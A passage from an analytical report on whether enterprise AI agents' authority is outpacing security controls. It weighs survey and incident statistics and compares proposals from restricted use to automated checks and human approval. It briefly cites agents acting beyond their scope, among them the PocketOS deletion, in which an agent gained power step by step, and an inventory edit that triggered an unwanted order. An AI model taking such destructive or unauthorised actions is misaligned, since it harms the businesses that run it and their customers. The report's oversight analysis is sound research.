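| Cloud Security Alliance | High visibility into agents and automated workflows | 68% |
| AIUC-1 briefing | Complete visibility into agents' permissions, tools or data access | 21% |
| Saviynt | Full visibility into AI identities | 8% |

The share falls from 90 to 8 percent as the wording gets stricter. The respondents also differed, and security chiefs may know more than other executives about what they can't see. The answers differed even more on detection. In Okta's survey, 95 percent of executives were confident they could detect AI acting outside its intended scope, while 95 percent of Saviynt's respondents doubted they could detect or contain misuse of agents.

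Okta argues that executives who report confidence are overconfident. Its survey gives this view some support, since 52 percent of the knowledge workers surveyed had used AI tools without approval. But all of those workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the share among employees in general is probably lower. Okta also sells security products, and could cite either high or low confidence among executives as a reason to buy them.

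Demanding standards also make the gap look wider. In Okta's surveys, 32 percent of organisations in 2025 and 34 percent in 2026 said they always applied the same controls to agents and other automated systems as to people. This is the closest thing to a measured trend in controls, but with samples of 260 and 292, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 10. The standard is also questionable, because a firm that gave its agents far less access than its employees would be safer than one that treated them alike, but might have to say that it didn't apply the same controls.

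Surveys can also understate the problem, even when respondents answer honestly, because executives can't report weak controls on agents they have never heard of. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 82 percent of organisations had discovered an agent or workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff had not known about. But the surveys probably exaggerate the contrast between nearly universal adoption and nearly absent governance.

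Other evidence about controls is still not reassuring. Freestone (2026), in *15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026*, reports that the data-security company Kiteworks asked 459 security, compliance and IT leaders about controls such as kill switches and monitoring of agents' behaviour, and no more than 31 percent had deployed any given control. In the ISACA poll in which most respondents did not know how fast they could halt an AI system, 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour. These figures are also self-reported, and a kill switch that has been deployed may not work.

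Surveys can miss sudden improvements too. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, many customers got an automated checker without having to draw up a strategy. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, argues in the AIUC-1 coverage that platforms should include isolation, short-lived credentials and full logs from the start, so that customers don't have to build them. If platforms did this, controls could spread about as fast as agents do. Platform changes could also spread a weak control, or a new power for agents, to thousands of firms at once.

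### Most agents still write software

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls in Anthropic's records from its public interface. The Decoder reports that business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. The data may exaggerate this concentration because it covers only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic's models are popular with programmers.

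Software engineering does not lead in McKinsey's survey. IDM reports that 12 percent of all respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. The survey measures how many organisations are scaling agents, whereas the other source counts tool calls. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls while fixing one bug, but an agent that answers questions from the company handbook needs only a few, so software can dominate the calls even if just as many firms use agents for other work.

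Both sources count against the broadest version of the practitioners' claim. Even in IT, only about one in eight respondents reported scaled use. Most of the activity is in software, where many mistakes can be reversed, although a small share of calls can account for a large share of the authority.

There is reasonable evidence that many organisations run agents without controls they could already have. The stronger claim, that agents' authority is growing faster than controls across businesses generally, is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test this by visiting the same firms every six months, listing the consequential actions that agents can take without approval, and planting harmful ones to see how many are stopped.

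### Incidents without a denominator

Rising harm would be more direct evidence that deployment is outrunning oversight. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 65 percent of organisations had an AI agent security incident in the past year, and that all of those affected reported some effect on the business. It also reports, from what appears to be the same survey, that 61 percent cited data exposure and 43 percent operational disruption. Token Security, which sells products for managing non-human identities, sponsored that survey.

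Other surveys give similar shares for different events. Okta's 58 percent combines incidents with close calls and covers AI in general. Kiteworks' 80 percent combines AI incidents with ordinary security incidents. The AIUC-1 briefing also gives 80 percent, but for "risky agent behaviors", which could include harmless actions in a test.

None of these figures is a rate per agent. If each of a firm's n agents has an independent chance q of causing an incident in a year, the chance that the firm has at least one is:

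P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a firm to have a 65 percent chance of at least one agent failing, each agent's chance of failure has to be about 10 percent if the firm runs 10 agents, but only about 0.1 percent if it runs 1,000. The survey result is consistent with either rate. Copies of one agent tend to fail together, which would change these numbers, but the survey result alone still couldn't determine the failure rate per agent.

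The share of firms with incidents can rise even as each agent becomes safer. A firm with 10 agents, each with a 5 percent chance of causing an incident, has a 40 percent chance of at least one. If it expands to 30 agents and halves the risk of each, its chance rises to 53 percent. This increase would support the claim that deployment is outrunning oversight, but it would not show that the controls on each agent had become worse.

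The best incident rates come from AI developers and testers, such as AISI's 10 bad runs out of 122 and Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations. The rates differ so much because the tests were different, and neither is a good guide to how an invoice agent would behave at an ordinary company. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that there are no large studies yet comparing incident rates between organisations with specific technical controls and those with only general governance. He compared the field with login security, where specific controls such as a second login step reduced breaches in a way that broad policy commitments did not. Koyejo co-founded a company that works on AI security, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he acknowledged that nobody has tested whether it holds for agents.

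### Four responses

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They put resilience, reversibility and risk containment before efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since a firm may be able to simplify or eliminate the task instead. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave the same advice to individuals.

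This advice assumes that today's controls can't safely contain agents in riskier work, and that an organisation can tell in advance which work is risky. At Black Hat, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity questioned the second assumption, asking whether an agent is low-risk just because all its components are, according to SC Media. He argued that in the PocketOS deletion, controls governed each step but not the whole process, and that the agent gained power as it went along when it should have been trusted less. Editing a stock record also looks low-risk, but the edit can lead another program to order 39 cases of sauce.

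A second group would expand agents' autonomy as they prove reliable. The agencies partly take this view, recommending phased deployment in which an agent gains access gradually and loses it after failures. So does the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "validated deployment" among its ten principles for managing agents, and say that AI's capabilities and deployment are growing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. But they also describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adoption, so on their view better evidence would make agents both safer and more widely used.

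In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Randall Degges of the security company Snyk suggests a way to decide when an agent is ready: log all of the AI system's decisions, have a person review whether they would have made the same ones, and calculate a score. As the score approaches 100 percent, engineers become confident enough to remove the person.

The method is better than intuition, but the score could mislead. Reviewers should make their own decision before seeing the agent's, because automation bias may lead them to agree with it. The score also gives a wrong £10 refund the same weight as a wrong £1 million payment. And it describes the model that made the logged decisions, which the provider may have since replaced. Wang proposes automatically running a fixed set of attacks whenever the model, its prompt or its configuration changes, and having people investigate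 any important differences. For this second group, the factual question is whether past reliability predicts future reliability well enough. It probably does so better for refunds than for attacks.

The third response is to replace approval of each action with automated controls. Emma Smith, head of security at Vodafone, said at the RSAC conference in March that security teams already rely least on the controls that depend on human behaviour. "A human in the loop is not the solution for the long-term," she said, at least for operations at scale. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said human approval was too slow for many defensive processes when the attacker is an agent. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, told the audience his company had already removed people from some high-confidence uses.

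TechTarget found the same doubts about relying on human approval at Black Hat in August, but IANS reports that security leaders there called for human oversight of high-risk actions, along with task-specific permissions and audit trails. At the nearby BSides conference, Emily Choi-Greene of security company ClearlyAI recommended narrowing what each model does and assuming that somebody will eventually manipulate it. Forrester's *Chasing AI Won’t Save You From Ignoring Endpoint Security* similarly argued for old principles such as least privilege and tightly managed access between systems.

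The dispute is about whether automated controls stop more harm than people do. They probably do on obviously dangerous commands, as Anthropic's comparison with its paid testers suggests, but the automated checker did badly on vague requests. Automated controls also need somebody competent to set them up, and a weak security team may do that badly. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx told IT Brew that many organisations lack the security maturity to take on more staff, let alone to let AI control their security.

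Mitchell and colleagues took the most restrictive position in a 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the risks to people increase as people give up more control to a system. They define a fully autonomous agent, roughly, as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. A purchasing agent with an enforced spending limit would not qualify, but a coding agent with its permission checks switched off comes much closer.

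The case against fully autonomous agents rests on the claim that risk keeps rising with autonomy and that controls can't fully compensate. Supporters of automated controls could reply that an agent working alone within strict, enforced limits may be safer than one with broad access and a tired supervisor. That is a good reply about limited agents, but they are not fully autonomous in this sense, so the case remains largely intact.

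### What waiting costs

Advocates of faster adoption say that attackers won't wait. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, argued at Black Hat that "beneficial use of AI lags behind malevolent use by choice", and that defenders must keep pace. According to Mastercard, which owns Recorded Future, the company's chief security and intelligence officer, Levi Gundert, gave defenders "six to 12 months" before they would be overwhelmed. His forecast puts that between February and August 2027.

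This argument applies mainly to defence, since a purchasing agent can usually wait an hour for approval without harm. Even one defender, David Boda of Nationwide Building Society, told the RSAC conference that he would not let an agent lead his defences today, although he saw it as part of his job to make that possible later.

For ordinary businesses, the cost of waiting is mostly lost savings. Suppose an agent would save a firm £200,000 a year but could cause a £5 million loss. The firm breaks even if the chance of that loss is 4 percent a year. At 6 percent, the expected loss is £300,000 and the firm should wait. If better controls cut the chance to 2 percent the following year, the expected loss falls to £100,000 and the firm should deploy the agent. But if the controls don't improve, the firm should keep waiting. Restricting agents "for now" is therefore temporary only if somebody is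 improving the controls.

The firm may also be able to reduce the possible loss instead of waiting for its probability to fall. If a spending limit and separate backups cap the loss at £500,000, a 6 percent annual chance of losing that much has an expected cost of £30,000 a year, and the agent is worth using now. But this calculation includes only the firm's own money. A customer who loses a place on a waiting list, or a patient whose records an agent exposes, bears some of the risk and gets none of the savings, so a firm that makes a sensible decision for itself may still deploy the agent too soon for everyone else.
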